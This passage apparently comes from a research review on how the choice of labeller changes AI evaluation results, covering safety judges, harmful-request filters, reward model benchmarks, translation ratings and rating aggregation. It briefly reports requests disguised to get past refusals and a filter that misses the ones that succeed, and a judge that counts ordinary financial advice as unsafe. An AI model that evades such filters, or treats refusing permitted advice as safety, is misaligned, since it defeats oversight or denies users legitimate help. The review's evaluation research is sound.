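Most of the variation in Zhang's results comes from copyright requests. Their harmful rate varies by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varies by more than 5.4. A quarter of the requests concern copyright, so they alone could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate varies. The shared definition requires "actionable information", which is a poor fit for requests to reproduce a text, and it doesn't make clear whether a partial quotation or a close paraphrase counts as harmful. The rate for harassment requests doesn't vary, but only because the judge never flagged an answer to one.

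The contrast helps explain an apparent conflict between Zhang's results and those of Alloula and colleagues, who found that new definitions of safety had little effect on judges' verdicts. In one dataset, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts but changed only about 5%, and omitting the definition barely affected accuracy. Zhang kept the definition fixed and still saw large changes. Both results make sense if judges have strong tendencies on clear cases, which instructions rarely override, and weak ones on borderline cases, where a slight change in wording can change the verdict.

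A further test by Alloula and colleagues supports this explanation. When they renamed the classes from "safe" and "unsafe" to "1" and "2" but kept the new definitions unchanged, the judges followed those definitions more than twice as well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) likewise found that two models' decisions to flag social media posts changed little as the written policy became more detailed. When the specific label changed, it usually changed to a related category, such as from one type of adult content to another.

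Judges with the same prompt can also disagree about what counts as harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges GPT-4o-mini's responses to two groups of requests. One group concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The other asked for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two labelers, was 0.60 for the first group when the judges labeled whether the English responses were safe. For the second group it was −0.04, which is no better than chance, although the judges' raw agreement was 74%.

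Claude Haiku 4.5 caused much of that disagreement. It labeled most of the second group's responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges accepted far more of them. An intervention that stopped a model from giving financial advice would appear to improve safety much more under Haiku's labels than under the other judges' labels.

### Harmful requests and harmful responses

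A harm label can apply to a request or to the response. Suppose a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves. A cautious labeler might mark the request as harmful, but a response that gives only a broad overview of well-known methods may be harmless. Haiku's labels showed the opposite pattern, with 73% of the requests in the regulated group rated safe but most of the responses rated unsafe.

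The distinction between harmful requests and harmful responses matters most for filters that decide whether to block a request before the model responds. Researchers often test whether these filters can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A filter that does well on this test may still miss requests that would produce harmful responses.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested this assumption with a filter that scores requests from a model's internal activity. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all presented in a form meant to get past a model's refusals. The filter separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.803. The researchers then let a Llama model answer the harmful requests, and a judge labeled 27 of the 100 responses harmful. The same filter separated the requests that led to those 27 responses from the other 73 with an AUROC of 0.220,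 far worse than guessing.

With its threshold set to block about 5% of harmless requests, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 harmful requests that would have failed anyway (42.5%), but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded (14.8%). This reduced harmful responses from 27 to 23. A developer who saw only the AUROC of 0.803 would probably expect a much larger reduction.

The two AUROCs are compatible because they compare different groups. The first compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and the second compares harmful requests that succeed with harmful requests that fail. A plausible reason for the low second score is that the model tends to refuse requests that it represents as harmful, and the filter uses those same representations. The requests that succeed would then mostly be ones that the model doesn't represent as harmful, so the filter would score them low too. Luo and colleagues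 have a different hypothesis, that the disguise weakens the signs of harm the filter uses and separately changes whether the model complies. When they trained a second filter on the outcomes, using the same internal features, its AUROC for successful requests was 0.930.

The outcome labels also come from LLM judges, and no human checked them. A second judge found only 14 harmful responses, all among the first judge's 27, but the filter's AUROC was again 0.220. The reversal did not appear on a Mistral model that gave harmful responses to 70% of the same requests, and the filter was close to chance there.

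Label sources also disagree more about requests than about responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with a "controversial" category, which users can count as either safe or unsafe to match their own policy. The report finds that existing test sets follow inconsistent policies, especially for requests. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested such classifiers against stricter and looser labels. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on requests was 19.2% lower with the looser labels than with the stricter ones, and its score on responses was 14.8% lower. Looser labels mark fewer items as harmful, which tends to lower any classifier's F1, so these drops don't show that a different classifier would rank first.

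### Safety training scored by people and by judges

Zhang ranked models rather than safety interventions. Few studies score a safety intervention with two or more label sources, and few of those compare several interventions on human labels. One of the closest, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), compares two ways of training OpenAI's models. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training rewards the model for being as helpful as possible while keeping the response itself safe. A labeling rule that counts only refusals as acceptable responses to harmful requests would favor refusal training, because it would penalize harmless partial answers.

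Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling the responses. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. An automated grader applied OpenAI's content policy and rated the safe-completion version safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see the policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 requests about illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained responses.

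The researchers also compared two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training), which differ in many other ways. The automated grader scored GPT-5 Thinking 9 points safer on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Human ratings were also higher for GPT-5 Thinking, at 90% against 85% for o3.

The agreement is encouraging because the people and the grader used different standards, but it may not hold for malicious requests about illegal behavior. In the controlled experiment, the automated grader's scores showed a small decline in safety on these requests. The human figures combine malicious requests with ambiguous and benign ones, so they don't show whether people saw the same decline.

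A second OpenAI evaluation shows how hard it can be to compare results from two label sources. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often an updated GPT-5 gave undesired responses on difficult mental health conversations. Clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, while automated graders compared it with an earlier GPT-5:

| Topic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians | Undesired responses before and after, automated | Fall, automated |
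|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The clinicians' labels and the automated graders' labels both showed an improvement on every topic. But the clinicians' labels showed the largest improvement on self-harm and suicide, where the automated graders' labels showed the smallest. The different baselines could explain this, so it isn't clear evidence that the labels disagree. The automated graders also apply the same written guidelines that OpenAI used to train the model, which could make their results more favorable. The clinicians' labels aren't a perfect standard either, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

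*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an older paper on toxic language, compares several interventions more directly. It tested three ways to reduce toxicity, alone and in combination, and scored the outputs with human ratings and with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The methods ranked in largely the same order on both measures. After the strongest interventions, however, most of the outputs that the classifier rated as very likely toxic were not toxic according to human raters.

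An intervention that makes toxic outputs rarer would somewhat lower the share of flagged outputs that are really toxic, even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, and that the classifier flags 90% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. Then 83% of the flagged outputs are really toxic. If an intervention reduces the toxic share of all outputs to 1%, only 31% of the flagged outputs are really toxic. The classifier would still rank the two conditions correctly.

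Some errors were more worrying because they depended on the topic. After one intervention, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A method could therefore improve its score by making the model avoid the subject, without making it less toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that training on filtered text made their models worse at modeling text about marginalized groups.

Human ratings also indicated that a later intervention reduced toxicity. In *Whispering Experts* (2024), people compared outputs from seven models with and without the intervention. They judged the modified model's output less toxic in 35% of cases and the original's less toxic in 14%.

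Even the same label source can produce a different ranking after an update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored existing outputs with a newer version of Perspective API. On a public leaderboard of 37 models, 24 changed rank, including one that moved from 35th to 23rd. Only 13 models had a different score, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores changed.

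The update also affected published comparisons of toxicity interventions. The toxicity score of UDDIA, a recent method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same outputs. But after rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the published results, and DAPT, an older method, looked less toxic. Researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, so a new method can seem better just because a more lenient version of the classifier scored it. The same could happen with an LLM judge if its provider updates the model.

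These human comparisons mostly support the direction of the automated results, but they don't show that the direction is always reliable. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, described earlier, switching from three LLM judges to one turned some of the patch's apparent benefits into apparent harms. Judges may also be less reliable on adversarial tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four safety judges were on average only slightly better than chance at matching human labels, though people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged.

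Many studies check a sample of the judge's labels instead of repeating the comparison with human labels. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which presents a safety method, people reviewed 76 responses the judge had labeled unsafe and 76 it had labeled safe. They disagreed with about 11% of the unsafe labels and less than 2% of the safe ones. That is good agreement, but the figures don't show whether the errors were spread evenly across the systems being compared.

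## Reward models under human, AI and correctness labels

Developers use a reward model's grades to train chatbots and to pick the best of several responses to show the user. They usually score a reward model by the share of response pairs in which it gives the labeled winner the higher grade, so random guessing gets 50%.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on who or what labels the better response. Suppose a user asks for a short program. One response has a friendly explanation, but its code fails on unusual inputs. The other is working code with no explanation. A user who doesn't run the code may prefer the explained version, labels based on automatic tests will favor the working code, and an LLM judge could choose either depending on its instructions. A reward model that prefers the explained version is therefore marked correct when the label comes from that user, but incorrect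 when it comes from the tests.

Researchers can also test a reward model by training a chatbot with it and measuring how good the chatbot is. This is closer to what developers want to know, but it requires a training run for each reward model, and researchers still have to choose how to measure the chatbot.

### Human votes and correctness checks

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) scored the same reward models on human votes, correctness checks and training results. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a chatbot with a reward model.) They excluded labels from LLM judges to avoid adding the judges' biases. Newer reward models have replaced the ones they tested, but the study's design still allows a direct comparison of label sources.

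The human labels were 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. The correctness labels came from 2,555 prompts in tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses sampled for each prompt. A program checked every response, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model.

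For the training results, nine reward models each chose better and worse responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are ranks:

| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Agreement with correctness checks | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
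|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% (1) | 69% (1) | 1216 (1) |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% (2) | 62% (4) | 1209 (2) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% (3) | 61% (tied 5) | 1176 (6) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% (4) | 60% (8) | 1204 (3) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% (5) | 63% (3) | 1173 (tied 7) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% (6) | 61% (tied 5) | 1189 (5) |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% (7) | 61% (tied 5) | 1172 (9) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% (8) | 64% (2) | 1200 (4) |
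| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% (9) | 56% (9) | 1173 (tied 7) |

Kendall's tau between the human and correctness rankings is 0.31. Athene-70B is first and Skywork-Gemma is last in both, but the rankings of the seven models in between agree no better than chance (tau = −0.19). OffsetBias ranks eighth on human votes and second on correctness.

Length explains some of the difference. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that picks the longer response. It matched 59.8% of the human votes, more than three of the nine reward models did. On the correctness pairs it scored 46%, below chance and below all nine. A reward model can therefore score higher on human votes by favoring length, but this doesn't help it identify correct answers.

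The human votes predicted the training results better. The ranking by human votes has a tau of 0.53 with the Arena ranking of the trained chatbots, compared with 0.33 for the ranking by correctness. Frick and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure of correlation.

Much of that advantage comes from the two Athene models, which four of the paper's authors helped build. Without them, the taus fall to 0.19 and 0.05. The order of the four lowest chatbots is also uncertain, because their scores are within 4 points of one another and each has a margin of error of about 10 points. None of the four scored above the original Llama model (1178).

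The training results were also measured by human votes from the same website, which gave the human labels an advantage. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlation with the human labels fell slightly, while the correlation with the correctness labels didn't change. The experiment gives some support for using human votes to choose a reward model that will please similar users. It doesn't show which labels to use to choose the reward model that best trains a chatbot to answer correctly.

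Even with the same labels, the ranking of reward models depends on how researchers summarize those labels. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots whose responses appeared in the human-labeled pairs. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma agreed least often with individual votes but came closest to the human ranking of the chatbots. How closely a reward model matched that ranking had almost no correlation with the training results.

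### Training results as a yardstick

Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, measured training results mostly with tests that have right answers. In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to test questions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The benchmark was much less useful for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots if they came from the same model family as the chatbot and had learned from similar prompts. Reward models built on a different base model, including some with top benchmark scores, produced much worse chatbots. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

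Training results therefore can't show which labels are right in general, because those results depend on the chatbot, the training method and how researchers grade the outcome. A label source has an advantage when its labels resemble that grading.

### Newer benchmarks and their leaderboards

Reward model researchers now usually report several benchmarks with different label sources. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, describes RewardBench 2, both of Frick and colleagues' sets, RMB, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. An LLM judge picks the winners in RMB, while JudgeBench is based on factual and logical correctness. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle differences and whether an attractive style skews their scores. Malik and colleagues chose correctness over preference for RewardBench 2 because preferences are subjective, although LLM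 judges supply its labels for factual accuracy.

The leaderboards seem to agree closely when the reward models vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues scored their 17 reward models on five benchmarks and found Pearson correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between the benchmarks. The correlation between Frick and colleagues' human and correctness sets was 0.93.

A Pearson correlation can be high even when the order of most models is uncertain, because very good and very bad models influence it heavily. On the nine reward models in the table above, the Pearson correlation between human and correctness scores is 0.74, while tau is only 0.31. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation more likely. Someone choosing among the best few models needs to know whether the benchmarks rank those models similarly.

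Strong reward models can be much better on one kind of label than on another. *Libra* (2025) presents a reward model that reasons before it grades. The largest version scored 77.3% on Frick and colleagues' correctness set and 77.1% on JudgeBench, well ahead of the models it was compared with. On Frick and colleagues' human preference set and on RMB, it was among the leaders but without a similar lead.

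Two benchmarks from 2026 make it possible to compare more leaderboards. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the response pairs on which two reward models disagreed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the winner. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested reward models on long research reports, with labels from Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini that people then checked. These are the taus for the models that appear in both of the published tables being compared:

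| Leaderboards compared | Shared models | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and the discrepancy study | 7 | −0.24 |
| RewardBench 2 and DeepResearch RewardBench | 4 | 0.33 |
| The discrepancy study and DeepResearch RewardBench | 4 | −1.00 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the RewardBench 2 table but comes last of ten in the discrepancy study. The discrepancy study and DeepResearch RewardBench share four models and rank them in exactly opposite orders, although LLMs supplied the labels for both. With so few models, these comparisons are very rough. Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation with RewardBench 2 across a wider range of models, including some very weak ones.

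The labels may not be the main reason for these differences, because the prompts and responses differ too. The discrepancy study also selects pairs on which two reward models prefer opposite responses. Only one of the two can match the judge, so the ten models' agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The Skywork model's 24.9% means the judge sided against it in about three quarters of its disputes with other reward models, but it could still be right on most ordinary pairs. The study also rescaled each model's grades using that model's lowest and highest grades, so one extreme grade could change which pairs were selected.

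### Ratings and comparisons

The format of a label can matter even when the same people or the same model provide it. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats. In one, the labeler rates each response separately from 1 to 7. In the other, the labeler picks the better of two responses or calls them equal.

GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled responses from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, in both formats. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to new prompts. Human evaluators judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

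| How people evaluated the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

In each evaluation format, the reward model trained on that format had the larger gain. The same was true when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the evaluating and when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons.

This is only weak evidence of a reversal. With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 0.7-point lead in the bottom row could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the comparison-trained model has a clear lead in one format but not in the other. That would still matter to a developer, who might pay for comparison labels because of an advantage that wouldn't appear in another evaluation format.

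Bansal and colleagues also report that the two formats gave inconsistent labels for about 60% of pairs, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the human labels, the two formats produced opposite winners for 14% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. The reason is unclear. The paper's abstract suggests that people favor dense answers more in ratings, but its discussion of an example describes the opposite.

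### When the labeler resembles the reward model

An LLM judge may unfairly favor reward models that share its preferences or errors. The risk is greatest when the reward model is a prompted LLM, as on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard. Gemini-2.5-Flash ranks first there with an average of 78.9%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro supplied many of the labels. In other studies, LLM judges have favored models from their own family.

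Liu and colleagues offer three arguments against this concern. They point out that neither of the two main labeling models is among the 19 models tested, and that only GPT-4.1 was both tested and used in labeling, where it scored some reports at an early stage. They had annotators with PhDs or in PhD programs check the labels. They also note that reward models that output a grade directly, instead of writing a verdict, kept a consistent order across the parts of the benchmark.

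Leaving out the exact labeling models helps, but models from the same families may still share traits with them. The overlap is also wider than the defense suggests, because Kimi K2-Thinking helped decide which reports to keep and a related model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, was among those tested. On simple pairs of reports, the three highest-scoring models were GPT-4.1 (91.9%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (87.5%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (81.9%), all of which have some connection to the labeling.

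The human check removes some bad labels, but it can also hide mistakes that the labeler and a tested model share. The researchers discarded pairs where people completely disagreed with the labeler. Suppose the labeler, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and a tested model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, make the same mistake on 10 of 100 pairs, and the annotators notice all ten. Flash would have ten errors if the labels were corrected, but none of them count if the pairs are discarded. A model that got those pairs right also gets no credit for them.

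The worry is that prompted LLMs have an unfair advantage over the models that output grades. The consistent order of those models is also irrelevant to this, because it only reflects how they compare with one another.

However, family resemblance probably doesn't explain the benchmark's main finding, that prompted LLMs do better than these other reward models. Two Qwen models with no known role in the labeling each averaged 77.8%, almost as high as Gemini-2.5-Flash and 14 points above the best of the models that output grades. A connection to the labeling also didn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-4.1 picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time. Prompted LLMs in general might still share preferences that people don't, and ranking all 19 models on purely human labels would test that.

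Training data can create a less visible kind of circularity. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two data sets, Skywork and the Tulu mix, the second of which consists of preferences from GPT-4o. On all five of the smaller base models, the Tulu-trained version scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factual accuracy than the Skywork-trained version. The Skywork-trained version scored higher on safety and on staying on topic. Because LLM judges had supplied the factual labels, it is unclear from the scores whether the Tulu data taught the reward models to recognize errors or taught them what LLM judges tend to accept.

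### Evidence that the judge makes little difference

The discrepancy study provides the best evidence against the idea that rankings of reward models depend on the judge. Luo, Cao and colleagues took 200 of their selected pairs and had three LLM judges label them. They also asked three language technology researchers to label the pairs and took the majority verdict:

| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GLM-4-Plus | Human majority |
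|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | | | 93.0% |

They conclude that the choice of judge has little effect on their findings. They don't report a separate ranking for each judge, but agreement this high limits how much the rankings could differ. If human labels replaced Claude's and differed on 5.5% of all 450 pairs, about 25 labels would change. If those changes were unrelated to the reward models, each model's agreement rate would move about 11% of the way toward 50%, and the order would stay the same on average.

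Some neighboring models could swap ranks because their agreement rates are close: 49.9% and 48.3% for the models ranked fourth and fifth, and 26.0% and 24.9% for the ninth and tenth. The leader, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, has a rate of 91.6% against 74.8% for the runner-up, so it would lose first place only if the changed labels were heavily concentrated on its pairs. The ranking was also very stable when the researchers repeated the experiment with new prompts and responses.

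Agreement was much lower in the other studies. The most accurate combination of LLM judges that Frick and colleagues tested matched 68.6% of the Arena votes. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 63% of cases initially and about 85% after discussion.

The selection of pairs may explain some of this gap. When two reward models disagree strongly, one has often made an obvious mistake that any competent judge will notice. Liu and colleagues instead kept pairs of reports with similar lengths and scores, which makes the better report harder to identify. Noise also matters, because a majority vote of three researchers is more consistent than a single vote from an anonymous user, and the researchers may have more similar standards than the public does.

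The judges in the discrepancy study also had the same task, which was to pick the better response overall. Claude was instructed to consider accuracy, clarity, conciseness, depth and several other qualities. In one published example, the question is what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide and trace the myth to a 1958 Disney film. Claude preferred the more comprehensive one, so a reward model fails this example in the study if it prefers the shorter one. The two responses might well tie on a correctness check.

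Replacing Claude with Gemini changes the judge but keeps the same standard. Frick and colleagues' experiment changed the standard by replacing human votes with correctness checks. The discrepancy study is good evidence that capable judges given the same instructions are interchangeable on pairs with clear winners, but it doesn't test whether a ranking based on overall quality would match one based on correctness.

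## How the choice of human raters and questions matters

When two label sources disagree, researchers often ask people to decide between them. Human labels also come from a labeling procedure, in which researchers choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Each of these choices can change which method ranks first.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

WMT, a long-running machine translation competition, ranks systems by the average score that people give their translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from leading 2020 entries (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021). Lower scores were better. A major error usually added 5 points and a minor one usually added 1, so a sentence with one serious mistranslation and two clumsy phrases scored 7.

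The researchers also collected ratings on a simple scale from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from a separate group of professionals. These are the ranks of the nine Chinese-to-English entries that WMT had scored, one of which was the work of human translators:

| Entry | WMT crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
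| Human translation | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| WeChat | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Tencent | 4 | 5 | tied 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 7 | 3 | tied 4 | 5 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked the human translation last, while both groups of professionals ranked it first. Kendall's tau between the first and last columns is 0, so half of the 36 pairs are in opposite orders.

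WMT's procedure used different raters and also had them compare each translation with a reference translation. The two middle columns isolate the effect of the raters better because both groups used the same scale, and the tau between them is only 0.08. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because the crowd workers gave one rating per sentence while the professionals gave three, and the crowd workers scored their top seven entries within 0.12 points of one another.

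The last two columns differ in the question asked but have the same kind of rater, and the tau between their rankings is 0.97. The two groups of professionals shared no members, so their agreement is a good reason to trust their ranking over the crowd workers'.

Besides the raters' expertise, the number of ratings and the choice of documents can also affect the ranking. For translations from English to German, WMT's raters were researchers and translators, yet their ranking had a correlation (tau) of only 0.29 with the error-based ranking, while the ranking from crowd workers using the 0–6 scale reached 0.82. WMT had collected less than half a rating per sentence and had raters judge different documents for different systems, so a system could rank higher just because its documents were easier to translate.

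The new labels also changed which automatic metrics looked best. Researchers judge these metrics by how closely they reproduce the human ranking of systems. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's scores with the professionals' error scores, the order of the metrics changed completely, and the average tau between the metrics and the human labels rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese. Almost all the metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's own raters did. A researcher who treated the WMT ranking as the truth would therefore have marked many metrics down where they correctly differed from it. With so few systems to rank, the exact order of the metrics is uncertain under either set of labels.

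*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert and crowd preferences between chatbot responses. In each of two datasets, the expert and crowd majorities picked opposite winners on about 9% of items, although both groups ranked the chatbots identically. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. A developer who validates a judge against crowd workers may therefore overestimate how well it would match experts.

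Groups of raters can also disagree because a question is vague. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labeled 90 items, partly on whether research had "substantially resolved" a scientific question. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.2. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to the instructions, which didn't specify how skeptical a reader should be. Hiring more experts would not fix that, because each would still have to decide how skeptical to be.

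### What raters are asked

What raters are asked can affect the results more than whether they are people or models. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters picked the better response in 100 pairs, using human-written criteria and, separately, criteria written by a Gemini model. They matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% with Gemini's. The same change lowered a Gemini judge's accuracy from 83% to 54%. Changing the criteria therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points in both cases, while replacing the people with the model lowered it by 7 to 9. The benchmark's labels may reflect the same standards as the human criteria, which would make the gap between the two sets of criteria look larger.

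Even a clear question can cause problems if raters can choose only one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied items where a single rater may consider more than one rating correct. This differs from ordinary disagreement, where each rater has one answer in mind but the answers conflict.

The comment "Only an idiot puts pineapple on pizza" is toxic if any insult counts, but not if friendly teasing is acceptable. A rater who sees both readings still has to choose one if the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice, and they use the term "response set" for all the ratings that a rater would accept.

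Suppose that 20% of people would accept only "toxic", 40% only "not toxic", and 40% either. When forced to choose, those who accept either pick "not toxic" three times out of four. Two LLM judges rate the same comment many times:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept either | Accept only "not toxic" | Pick "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
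| Judge A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A has the same response sets as people but picks "toxic" nine times out of ten when both answers are acceptable. Its most common forced choice is "toxic", while people's is "not toxic", so a standard validation counts it as wrong. Judge B matches the human forced choices perfectly, although it never identifies the comment as ambiguous.

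Which judge is better depends on what the labels are for. A website might want to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It would hide this comment if it used people's response sets or Judge A's, but not if it used Judge B's. A website that wants to punish users only for unmistakable abuse would need a different rule. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the labels should decide how to treat ambiguous items, which is impossible if the raters have already resolved the ambiguity in their own ways.

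Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not help, because the human result of 30% "toxic" could come from the people in the table or from people whose judgments match Judge B's exactly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task specifies what raters should do when several ratings seem right. One option is to add a "maybe" rating and define when to use it. Another is to ask for every acceptable rating, then compare how often people and the judge accept each one. On the pineapple comment, the squared differences between these acceptance rates add up to 0 for Judge A and 0.10 for Judge B, so Judge A matches people better on this measure.

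Guerdan and colleagues compared LLM judges on tasks that included toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In a toxicity task with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on forced choices. On reconstructed response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 tasks and nine LLMs, and reports that a judge chosen by forced-choice agreement can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets.

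These figures depend on an assumption. The researchers had only forced choices from people, so they reconstructed the human response sets by assuming how likely someone who picked "not toxic" was to have also accepted "toxic". (The equivalent chance in the pineapple example is 30 out of 70, or 43%.) If the chance is zero, Claude is the best judge in the toxicity task, but Mistral Small overtakes it once the chance reaches about 30%. Guerdan and colleagues consider 30% plausible because the estimates for Claude and Mistral Small were 32% and 44%. But the estimates for three other LLMs were between 4% and 11%, and none of these estimates measures how people behave. The 30% loss is therefore something that could happen if people often see both answers as reasonable.

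The same problem can change how safety interventions rank. Suppose intervention A leaves 10% of responses clearly toxic and none ambiguous, while intervention B leaves 5% clearly toxic and 15% ambiguous. If raters mark every ambiguous response "not toxic", B's measured toxicity rate is half of A's. But a developer who also wants to avoid ambiguous responses would prefer A, because 20% of B's responses are toxic or ambiguous, compared with 10% of A's.

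### How the answers are combined

Most studies collect several ratings per item and take the majority vote. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias et al., 2026) compares this with two rules that give more weight to reliable raters. The first, Dawid-Skene (1979), estimates how often each rater gives each label to items of each true class, so it can distinguish a strict rater from a careless one. It then picks the most probable label. The second, also called STABLEVAL, uses a similar model of the raters but keeps the probabilities, so a response that is probably safe earns partial credit.

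Suppose that Ana labels a response unsafe, while Ben and Cara label it safe. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time, and half of all responses are safe. The two possibilities then have these weights:

- unsafe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the response is safe is 0.018 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 0.2. If a safe response earns the system 1 point and an unsafe one earns 0, the rules give the following credit, including when one rater drops out and the others' reliabilities stay the same:

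| Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Without Ben | Tie | 0 | 0.14 |
| Without Ana | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Removing Ben hardly affects STABLEVAL but leaves the majority vote tied. Removing Ana reverses the Dawid-Skene label and changes STABLEVAL's credit by about half a point, but doesn't affect the majority vote. Keeping probabilities makes sudden changes smaller, but it can't replace the information a good rater provided.

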